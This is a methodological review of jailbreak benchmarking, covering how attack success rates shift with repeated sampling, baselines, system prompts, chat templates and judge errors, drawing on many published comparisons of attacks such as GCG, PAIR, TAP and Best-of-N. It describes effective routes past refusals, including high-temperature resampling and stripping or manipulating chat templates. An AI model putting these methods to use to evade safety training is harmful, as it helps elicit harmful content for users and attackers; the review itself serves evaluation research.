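With one attempt per request at the high temperature, the attacker succeeds on 16 easy requests instead of 20, but also on four hard ones, which brings the total back to 20. After 49 attempts per request, the attacker has almost certainly broken every easy request and about 92% of the hard ones.

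Most of the reported gain therefore comes from sampling many answers at a temperature high enough to make them differ. With a single answer each, the plain requests scored about 0.2, below the 0.31 that Huang and colleagues reported for GCG, so the order of the two methods may well reverse at one attempt. The rerun did not include GCG, so it doesn't show which method is better with many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked.

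*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an equal comparison. It tests 17 attacks on 160 requests and allows the decoding method 50 answers per request. It appears to count GCG as successful on a request if any candidate prompt works, though its description is brief. The decoding method led GCG by 72% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, but trailed it by one point on Llama 3 and four points on Llama 3.1. The model, requests and judge all differ from the 2023 paper's, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the counting alone.

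### The plain request as a baseline

If repetition alone raises success rates this much, an attack that makes many attempts needs a baseline that makes just as many. Papers often use a single answer to the unaltered request as the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2. The judge marked at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the published attacks on that model, a random search called LAA, had reached 88%.

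The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap between them means little. Even with one judge, the gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors on 160 requests. Repetition may not account for all of the 83% either, because the single-attempt rate rose noticeably with temperature on this 7B model, unlike on the 13B one.

Chu and colleagues' results allow attacks to be compared with repeated sampling under one judge, because their decoding method sends the plain request 50 times under varied settings. On Llama 2 7B, one answer to the plain request succeeded 31% of the time, 50 answers reached 72%, and LAA reached 88%. LAA's 16-point lead is more than three standard errors, so LAA adds something beyond repetition. The other 15 attacks all scored below 72%, and seven scored below the 31% for asking once. Several of those seven are fixed templates tried only once, so the attacks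 didn't have equal budgets.

The requests themselves make the baseline look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the "political activities" category against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would not violate it for two. Many are only questions about whether the model can do something.

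In six of the 16 categories, including political activities and adult content, plain requests with no attack applied succeeded 78% to 94% of the time on average across models. Those six categories supplied over three quarters of all plain successes. The attacks lowered the average success rate in all six and raised it in the other ten. For illegal activities, it rose from 3% to 42%. An overall average combines these opposite effects, so an attack's rank depends partly on how many mild requests the test contains.

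Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 more plainly harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, none passed a judge based on StrongREJECT's criteria, but 50% of requests yielded a passing answer within 100 attempts. After reading the answers informally, they estimated that the true figure was closer to 42%. Their eight attacks, which used between one and 25 answers each, succeeded on at most 30% of the same requests with the same model and judge. They recommend testing the unaltered request with the same number of answers as the attack, as well as with the usual single answer.

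### A reversal with two causes

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna 7B: DeepInception, which places the request inside a fictional scenario, and the rewriting attack, which rephrases it repeatedly.

| | Original protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |
| DeepInception | 32% (one answer) | 66% (five answers) |

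Rewriting's 32-point lead became a 50-point lead for DeepInception. With 50 requests, these gaps are about 3.4 and 5.9 standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain the reversal, although nobody has repeated the runs.

DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% to 66% when only the number of answers per request changed, from one to five. If every request had the same 32% chance of success per answer (p), five answers would raise the rate to 85%. If each p were 0 or 1, the rate would stay at 32%. The measured rate lies between these limits.

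Cutting the rewriting attack from 25 answers to five also cut its starting points from five to one. Each round builds on the previous one, so a search that starts badly may stay bad, and five fresh starts can help more than five further rounds. The success rates suggest that the number of starts matters. If one search has a 16% chance of success on every request, five independent searches would succeed 58% of the time, not far from the measured 64%. Testing this would require running five searches of one round each, which gives five answers from five starting points.

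The revised protocol also equalises only the number of answers considered for the final verdict. The rewriting attack still makes more calls to the target model than DeepInception does, because it uses that model to rephrase its prompts and check for refusals.

### Best, average and combined success

Most attacks have settings of their own, and a paper's headline figure often comes from the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to report next to it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best configuration stands above the average one:

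$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 when all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. With $S(v)$ for the set of requests that configuration $v$ breaks, and $R$ for the whole test set, it is

$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\big|}{|R|}$$

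The researchers tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, a second language model writes the prompts and revises them after seeing the target's answers. The researchers combined three system prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of revision, for nine configurations. These templates instruct the attacking model, so the results don't measure the effect of changing the target's system prompt. Bijection learning sends requests in an invented code, and the researchers tested 36 configurations of it.

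| Attack and target | Best | Mean | VSM | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The PAIR unions combine the three templates after three rounds. On Mistral, bijection learning beats PAIR when compared by best configuration but loses when compared by the average. Under each attack, the target models rank in the same order whichever column you use, so the choice of summary here affects only the ranking of attacks.

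The mean depends on which configurations researchers include. On Qwen3, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations never succeeded. Leaving them out would lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59 without any change in the attack. Most of PAIR's apparent sensitivity to configuration comes from averaging searches with different numbers of rounds. If we keep only the three-round configurations, its VSM falls from 0.43 to 0.14 on Mistral and from 0.31 to 0.11 on Qwen3.

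Union Coverage has the same problem as the best of 392 answers, because combining configurations also adds attempts. Maple and colleagues conclude that the PAIR templates are complementary because they break different requests. But two runs of the same template could also break different requests by chance, and they did not rerun the best configuration to check for this.

The published rates allow a rough test. The last column below gives the share of requests on which we would expect at least one template to succeed if each template's successes fell on requests at random, independently of the others.

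| Target | Rounds | Best template | Measured union | Union expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |

The measured union is slightly below the chance figure in all six rows. It would tend to be above that figure if the templates specialised in different requests, and below it if some requests were hard for every template. These figures therefore give no sign of specialisation, though the two effects could be offsetting each other. Running the best template three times would separate the two effects.

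The best configuration's rate is also likely to be too high when researchers choose the configuration and measure its rate on the same requests. If nine configurations all had a true rate of 50%, the highest-scoring one would score about 57% on 100 requests. Choosing the configuration on one set of requests and reporting its rate on another removes this bias.

### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

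In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) reran eleven attacks under the same budget. They counted every answer the target model generated, including refusals and answers an attack used for warming up. They chose these target calls as the unit because every attack without access to the model's internals has to make them, and because providers limit them and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Computation would be harder to use as the unit because outsiders can't measure it for closed models.

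Eight of the attacks can keep producing new prompts. The table gives their success rates on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, averaged over five target models, with each attack's rank in brackets. Best-of-N, from Hughes and colleagues, attacks by making random text changes.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) | 97.8% (1) | 99.4% (1) |
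| TAP | 16.4% (2) | 36.4% (2) | 59.6% (2=) | 71.6% (4) |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% (3) | 27.2% (4) | 59.6% (2=) | 78.6% (2) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% (4) | 26.6% (5) | 44.6% (5) | 60.6% (5) |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% (5) | 17.4% (7) | 30.2% (8) | 39.8% (8) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% (6) | 24.4% (6) | 55.0% (4) | 77.2% (3) |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% (7) | 10.0% (8) | 33.8% (7) | 44.2% (7) |
| PAIR | 0.8% (8) | 29.8% (3) | 43.0% (6) | 54.4% (6) |

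The same attack always ranks first, and its lead is too large to be due to chance. PAIR rises from last to third within five calls, then drops to sixth. Some of this reordering is noise, since the attacks ranked third to sixth at five calls are within about five points of one another.

The clearest reversal in ranking is between TAP and Best-of-N. On Llama 3.1 8B with 200 HarmBench requests, TAP leads 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but Best-of-N leads 96.0% to 91.5% at 100. TAP's lead is well established, at about 3.5 standard errors, while Best-of-N's is less certain, at about 1.9. Feng and colleagues measured a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini.

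The averages depend heavily on the target models. At 100 calls on JailbreakBench, Best-of-N leads TAP by 23 and 43 percentage points on OpenAI's two open models but trails it by 30 on GPT-4o. Without the two open models, TAP would average 90% and Best-of-N 80%. The ranking also depends on the model that writes the attack prompts. When He and colleagues replaced the Qwen model with a Mistral model, Rainbow Teaming fell from third place to fifth.

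They resampled the requests to estimate how much the curves could vary by chance, and found the broad patterns stable on the two targets they checked. They caution against reading much into small gaps at a single budget. Resampling saved results can't show what a fresh run would give. Best-of-N uses no attacking model, yet its HarmBench success rate on one target is 92.0% in one of their tables and 85.5% in another, which suggests that rerunning an attack can change its success rate by several points.

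Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can still differ in total effort, because they also call an attacking model of their own. To succeed on 60% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call, but it called its attacking model about 17 times per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and averaged about seven calls to its attacking model. ReNeLLM suits an attacker who fears being banned for calling the target too often, while one whose main expense is computing might prefer PAIR.

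All the target models ran at temperature 0, which favours attacks that write new prompts over those that reuse fixed templates. The three attacks outside the table each use five to eight fixed templates. Repeating a template at temperature 0 gains nothing, so He and colleagues stopped after one pass. One of these attacks, CodeAttack, averaged 90.7% on HarmBench with eight calls, compared with 81.3% for Best-of-N with 100. With sampling, an attacker could use the remaining 92 calls to retry templates that had failed, so an attack ranking at 100 calls might be different at the temperatures people actually use.

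## Experiments that change the system prompt or chat template

Changing the deployer's system prompt or the chat template can move a model's attack success rate (ASR) by tens of percentage points, even when the requests, attack, budget and temperature stay the same.

### Why the format matters

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on example conversations laid out in its chat template. A tester who drops or alters that layout gives the model text unlike its safety training, and so measures a different system from the one people use. This is what the target model receives in three versions of one test:

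| Version | Text the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Full format | A marker that opens the system turn, the deployer's instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that opens the model's turn |
| No system prompt | A marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that opens the model's turn |
| No template | The request alone |

The last version contains nothing to indicate that the user has finished speaking and that an answer should follow, so the model may answer, refuse, or continue writing the request.

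The format also matters during fine-tuning. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model raised ASR on one safety test by 37 points with its chat template and 13 points without it. On a second test, the rise was smaller with the template (2 points) than without it (9 points).

### Safety prompts and the order of models

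The best-known early case is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 with a long default system prompt telling it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Meta later recommended dropping the prompt because it caused too many false refusals, according to the notice reproduced in *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024). *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) kept it in every test because its strictness suited the study, while other studies dropped it. Results published for "Llama 2 7B" therefore cover two different systems, one with the prompt and one without.

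In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) measured the effect of a safety prompt by running two attacks on five open models with and without it, using 50 AdvBench requests.

| Target model | AutoDAN, no prompt | AutoDAN, safety prompt | PAIR, no prompt | PAIR, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 88% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
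| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 64% | 68% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 82% | 88% | 60% |

The prompt lowered every rate and reversed no pair of models. The two Llama models did become indistinguishable, because neither can score below zero.

Giving the prompt to only some of the models distorts a ranking far more. Under AutoDAN, Qwen and Vicuna are almost tied when neither has the prompt. Vicuna looks 24 points safer if only Vicuna has it, and Qwen looks 30 points safer if only Qwen does. Some published work uses unequal prompts. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) gives each model its own default, so Llama 2 gets the strict prompt and Vicuna gets a sentence asking for helpful, detailed and polite answers. The paper also notes that the choice of system prompt affects how well attacks and defences work.

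In a later experiment, the order did change. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, tested older open models on all 520 AdvBench requests, with and without a short prompt asking for caution and harmlessness. The table shows the results for an attack that encodes the request, all scored by the same judge.

| Target model | With the prompt | Without it |
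|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-Anthropic | 8.3% | 16.5% |
| Zephyr-DPO | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Mistral-CAI | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr-SFT | 96.2% | 92.9% |

Mistral-Anthropic and Zephyr-DPO, both fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, swap ranks depending on whether the system prompt is used. Mistral-Anthropic leads by about 1.9 standard errors with the prompt, and Zephyr-DPO leads by about 2.9 without it, so the evidence for Zephyr-DPO's lead is stronger. The other four models keep their ranks. The gap between the safest and least safe models is too large for this prompt to plausibly close.

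The same two models also change places under an attack that adds meaningless tokens to the request, but in the opposite direction. Mistral-Anthropic is worse than Zephyr-DPO with the prompt (15% against 9%) and better without it (8% against 13%). This second reversal is weak evidence because the attack added 60 tokens for Mistral-Anthropic and only 20 for Zephyr-DPO. In another table in the paper, Mistral-Anthropic scores only 7% with the prompt and 20 tokens. Zephyr-SFT also scores 85% in one table and 95% in another under what appears to be the same set-up, so rerunning the attack can apparently change a result by more than the gaps between the two models.

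Machado and colleagues report a significance test of whether each model's answers changed between two prompts. The answers changed for four of the six models in the table. The test does not show whether the order of any two models changed, so readers have to work that out from the rates.

### Safety prompts and the order of attacks

A safety prompt can change the ranking of attacks by weakening some more than others. Xu and colleagues ran seven attacks on Vicuna 13B with and without Self-Reminder, a defence that uses the system prompt to remind the model to answer responsibly. On 50 AdvBench requests, Self-Reminder reduced the success rate of AdvPrompter, which uses a trained model to write text that is added after the request, from 44% to 10%, but reduced PAIR's only from 36% to 32%.

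The pattern was similar on 100 requests from another collection, with AdvPrompter falling from 45% to 12% and PAIR from 41% to 31%. On both sets, the two attacks are too close to separate without the reminder, but PAIR leads by about three standard errors when it is added. PAIR may decline less because it revises its prompts and can adapt to how the reminder changes the target's behavior, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

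Differences in system prompts make attack success rates from different papers hard to compare, even when the target model has the same name. Xu and colleagues report that GCG was originally tested against models with a safety prompt and AutoDAN against models without one, so AutoDAN had easier targets.

### Changing the template

Changing the template has reordered models more than changing the system prompt has. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sent the 520 AdvBench requests to four open models in several formats, with no other attack, and used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text, to judge the answers.

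| Format | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own template | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 22.9% |
| No template | 12.7% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 55.6% |
| One template from another developer | 3.3% | 0.2% | 37.9% | 9.0% |

With their own templates, the two Llama models are tied as the safest. Without a template, Llama 2 gives harmful answers to 13% of requests and Llama 3 to 50%, making Llama 3 less safe than Vicuna too. The order of Llama 3 and Vicuna reverses, with rates of 65% and 91%, when Jiang and colleagues count every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. The gap between the two Llama models is wide under both judges.

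The bottom row shows a clearer reversal. Mistral is much less safe than Vicuna when each uses its own template, but much safer when both use the borrowed one. The reversal appears with both judges, and the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The borrowed template lowered Mistral's rate from 23% to 9%, so an unfamiliar template doesn't always weaken refusals. A tester who gave all four models the same template for fairness would have got a ranking that mostly reflected how each model responds to an unfamiliar template.

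Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect under attack when they replaced each model's default template with a plain "zero-shot" one. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 14% to 68% on Llama 3 and from 28% to 46% on Llama 2, which reversed their order. PAIR produced the same reversal on a smaller scale. With 50 requests, the gaps between the two models are only about 1.2 to 2.3 standard errors, but under both attacks Llama 3 depended more on its template than Llama 2 did. The plain template made Vicuna and Mistral slightly harder to break with AutoDAN. The gap between the safest and least safe of the five models shrank from 76 points to 36.

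Smaller changes to the template or system message can matter too. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a separate paper from the one on repeated sampling. They counted a request as broken if any prompt from the attack's 250 steps worked. The rate was 77% with Meta's recommended template and 85% with the default template in a widely used software library, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors. Leaving out the system message lowered the rate to 47%, a drop far larger than chance would explain.

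That last result contradicts the usual expectation that a model without a system prompt is easier to break. The paper does not explain it. The model may be safer without the message, or GCG may search less effectively in that format. The experiment tested only one model, so it shows that these details change ASR, but it cannot show whether they change a ranking.

### What is known about current models

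The results above come from open models of at most 13 billion parameters, nearly all released in 2023 and 2024. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It gave 13 models the same requests, without any jailbreak attack, under 72 system prompts and with no system prompt. The prompts fell into eight families, including ones that told the model to put direct answers first, to put refusal first, or to ask about unclear requests.

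They wanted to know whether a prompt helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only makes it refuse more of everything. To separate the two, they borrowed a pair of measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower $c$ means it refuses both more readily.

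The prompts mainly changed $c$, which averaged 0.55 under the answer-first prompts and 0.30 under the refusal-first ones. All 13 models had a lower $c$ under the refusal-first prompts. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, a drop from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The average $d'$ stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 across prompt families, while individual values for the ten open models ranged from about 1 to 3.

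One prompt tested in *PsychoSafe* (2026) fits this pattern. It raised one model's refusals of harmful requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. $c$ fell from 0.44 to −0.04, while $d'$ rose from 1.34 to 1.50, an increase that could be due to chance. The trade-off doesn't always occur. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety prompt made all three tested models safer, and GPT-4.1's refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 3.3% to 1.7%.

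A prompt can change the order of models only if it affects some models more than others. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test for this directly, and their analysis leaves such uneven effects in the unexplained variation, together with noise. Their results still put a rough limit on these effects, because for $c$ the variation between models is about 16 times the unexplained variation and about 40 times the variation between prompt families. Models that differ widely in their readiness to refuse therefore probably keep their order under most of these prompts, but models that are close together might not.

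This evidence about jailbreak rankings has several weaknesses. A response that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful, since about a third of all responses asked the user for clarification. The ten open models received 850 requests each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 each. The set shared by all 13 models had only eight harmful requests, so one changed answer moves a model's refusal rate on that set by 12.5 percentage points. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a human checker agreed with 69% of the final labels in a sample of frontier-model answers.

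A safety prompt usually lowers ASR without changing the order of models whose ASRs are far apart, but some pairs of older models with similar ASRs have swapped places. None of these experiments tests jailbreaks on current frontier models with several system prompts and enough requests to tell whether their ranking holds.

### Who controls the format

The most useful ranking depends on why the format differs from the one in the test. An evaluator may have made a mistake, a deployer may have chosen a system prompt, or an attacker may be able to rewrite the whole format.

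Evaluators can easily use the wrong chat template. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) examined eight open models and found that only four of their papers described the template used in training, and that one stray character in the template can weaken refusals. Template errors can also make a model look safer. Llama 2 begins every answer with an invisible whitespace token, and Beyer and colleagues found that GCG's success rate was 91% when the attack software allowed for that token and 63% when it did not. Correcting the format and rerunning the test fixes such errors in a ranking.

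A system prompt, by contrast, is a legitimate choice, and a company comparing models for its own product needs to rank complete systems. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) pairs Gemma 3 4B with 100 realistic system prompts, which cover tone, persona and subject area, among other things, and treats each pairing as a separate system to test with 2,622 attack prompts. A company can do the same on a small scale by testing each candidate model with the prompt it intends to use.

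Products built on a model often add tools and several rounds of processing as well. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with their base models, allowing three attempts per request. One agent, STELLA, answered science questions better than its base model with no change in ASR, but some other combinations of agent and model had large increases. Because these agents change much more than the system prompt, we can't attribute the increases to the prompt alone. The results still show that a robustness score for the bare model may not apply to the product.

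When a model's weights are public, an attacker can run it and control the format completely. The relevant attack success rate is then the one under the worst format the attacker can find. Jiang and colleagues tried several manipulations, and the most effective one for each model reached 36% on Llama 2 and between 90% and 95% on Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral. The last three had ranged from 0% to 23% with their own templates, but were about equally unsafe under these manipulations. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), omitting the template gave 19% on Gemma 3 4B and 13% on a DeepSeek model, while searching for a damaging format raised the rate to 99% on both. Testing one accidental error, such as a missing template, is therefore a poor guide to the rate an attacker could reach by searching.

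The company hosting a closed model normally builds the template, so users control only their own messages. In 2024, however, Jiang and colleagues were able to change the format through the GPT-3.5 interface, which raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 6% to 77%. The Claude and Gemini interfaces did not allow the same change. Customers who build on a hosted model can usually write the system prompt even when they can't change the template. A malicious developer could choose the most permissive system prompt, so a test with the provider's recommended prompt would understate that risk.

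### The same settings or the recommended ones

Each model should use its own chat template. Sharing one template is unfair to every model except the one it was written for, because the other models' developers did not train them on that format. The Mistral and Vicuna results show that this mismatch alone can reverse a ranking.

The case for a shared system prompt is stronger. If every model has the same instructions, or none, a difference in ASR can't come from one developer having written a stricter prompt. This helps when comparing the effects of safety training. But a shared prompt may still affect some models more than others, since a model may respond more strongly to phrasing like that in its own training data. Leaving the prompt out isn't neutral either, as the 30-point drop for Llama 3.1 shows. Some models can't be given a shared prompt at all, like the one in *DuplexJail* whose released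 interface accepts no system prompt.

Testing models with their recommended system prompts comes closer to what users encounter, provided deployers follow the recommendations. It also lets a developer improve its model's rank by recommending a very strict prompt. When Meta withdrew Llama 2's default prompt, the model's recommended configuration became more permissive even though its weights had not changed. A ranking based on recommended settings therefore needs a date and the full text of each prompt.

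Counting refusals of harmless requests shows whether a strict developer prompt lowers ASR only by making the model refuse more of everything. Rankings by ASR and by harmless refusals can differ widely even when the prompt stays the same. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested frontier models on biology questions and scored each by the share of harmful requests it refused minus the share of harmless ones it refused. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often overall. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but scored close to zero because it barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

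Someone choosing between models for general use would learn most from testing each model twice with its own chat template, once with a neutral system prompt shared by all the models and once with its developer's recommended prompt. If two models keep the same order in both tests, the choice of prompt hardly matters to the comparison. If the order changes, the apparent advantage comes more from the instructions, which a deployer can copy or discard, than from the model.

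## When extra successes are judging errors

Each additional attempt by an attacker also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a tester counts a request as broken whenever the judge flags any answer to it, one false alarm is enough, even if the other 99 verdicts are correct. This is the most serious objection to testing with many attempts, because judging errors alone could make ASR@N rise with N.

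### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags a share f of its harmless answers, called the false positive rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

This is the formula for repeated attacks with f in place of p. Nguyen and colleagues use it to show that a judge with a 1% error rate would mark 39.5% of perfectly safe requests as broken within 50 attempts. The table extends their example.

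| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

A judge that is wrong on 1% of harmless answers would look excellent in an ordinary validation test, which scores one answer at a time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model often refuses a request in similar words each time, and a judge that classifies the refusal correctly once will probably do so again. If all the errors fall on one request in a hundred, the false success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. The 63% is therefore the most an average error rate of 1% can produce in 100 attempts.

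When a request sometimes yields harmful answers, the chance that the judge flags a single answer is

$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. Even when p is zero, q is at least f. With t = 1 and f = 1%, false alarms make up 8% of flagged answers if p is 10%, but 91% if p is 0.1%. The safer the model, the more of its apparent successes are errors.

If the judge misreads every model equally often, the errors narrow the gaps between models. Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge misreads 2% of its refusals as harmful. A second model always complies with 30% of requests and refuses the rest, and the judge misreads only 0.1% of its refusals. The first model scores 2% after one attempt and 87% after 100, while the second scores 30% and then 37%, which would look the same on a chart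 as a genuine reversal.

Judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Programmers face the same problem when they let a model write code until a program passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, accepted programs that passed a benchmark's own tests and then checked them against a much larger set. More attempts can't correct a wrong program that passes, so the tests' errors limit how accurate the results can get. Weaker models produced more false passes. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

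A jailbreak attacker doesn't face the same cap, because someone who can recognize a useless answer can discard it and ask again. Judging errors distort the tester's estimate of the risk but don't reduce the risk.

### A hundred answers to fifty plain requests

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8. The results show how much judges can disagree. The one-answer figures below come from their main benchmark run.

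| Judge | One answer | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | not reported | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Some of the answers it accepted were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

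The three automated judges agreed perfectly on single answers, so a single-attempt test did not reveal that two of them were unsuitable for repeated attempts. An error rate of a few percent is enough to explain the keyword result. If a judge had a 4% chance of counting each harmless answer as a successful jailbreak, it would make no errors on 50 single answers 13% of the time, but with 100 attempts at each request, it would count all 50 requests as broken 43% of the time.

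Judging errors explain only part of the rise. The reader found a harmful answer for about 21 of the 50 requests (42%), compared with 25 for the strict judge, and largely agreed with the strict judge on the cases that judge had flagged. Repetition therefore raised the success rate from about zero to about 40%, and keyword matching made the effect look more than twice as large. The 42% is rough because it rests on one author's subjective judgement, and the experiment covered only one old model.

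### An attack that ranked first and last

Changing the judge can also change how attacks rank. The next table shows results from the same study, averaged over three target models, with each attack's rank among eight in brackets. The translation attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data, and the persuasion attack rewrites it as a persuasive appeal.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
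|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% (1) | 62.7% (1) | 2.7% (8) |
| PAIR | 91.3% (2) | 46.0% (2) | 20.7% (6) |
| DeepInception | 66.0% (4=) | 0.0% (8) | 37.3% (2) |
| Persuasion | 62.0% (7) | 6.7% (5=) | 52.7% (1) |

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers to the translation attack that the classifier's selection model had picked. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Translating a request without refusing it gives the attacker no help, so the strict judge's figure of 2.7% is much more believable.

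The persuasion attack's first place under the strict judge, Qwen3-30B, is less secure. Qwen3-30B also wrote the attack's prompts and may be biased towards answers to its own wording. It was also used to help choose PAIR's prompts, but PAIR came only sixth. Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3-30B's judgements against independent human labels.

Averaged over the eight attacks, the models ranked in the same order under every judge, with Llama 2 safest, Qwen3 second and Vicuna third. Their attack success rates were 45%, 74% and 87% with keyword matching, and 10%, 23% and 47% with the strict judge. With the classifier, Llama 2's rate was only three percentage points lower than Qwen3's.

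Model rankings do not always stay the same when the judge changes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite published results for one attack on two Claude models, both now superseded. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. If both judges were meant to measure the same thing, at least one of these rankings must be wrong.

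### What people find among flagged answers

Beyer and colleagues used an automated judge to compare one greedy answer with fifty sampled ones, so their comparison is open to the same objection. Their human check, described earlier, confirmed 59% of the flagged greedy answers and 54% of the sampled answers that were the only one flagged for a request.

Their correction treats every flagged answer as a separate chance of a genuine success. Most broken requests had several flagged answers, so the correction lowers GCG's fifty-answer rate on Gemma only from 73% to 70%. The corrected rate may still be too high, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request may wrongly flag every answer to it. The single-answer corrections also don't match the human check, since the corrected rates are about 79% of the originals and the check implies 59%.

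A harsher correction multiplies the single-answer rates by 0.59 and the fifty-answer rates by 0.54, however many flagged answers each request had. For GCG, it gives these results:

| Target model | One answer, as judged | One answer, corrected | Fifty answers, as judged | Fifty answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 15% | 73% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 19% | 65% | 35% |

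After the correction, one greedy answer still understates the risk from fifty attempts, since both models' rates still roughly double or more. The evidence that the models swap ranks is weaker, because each leads by only four points when it is ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce on 100 requests. The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models.

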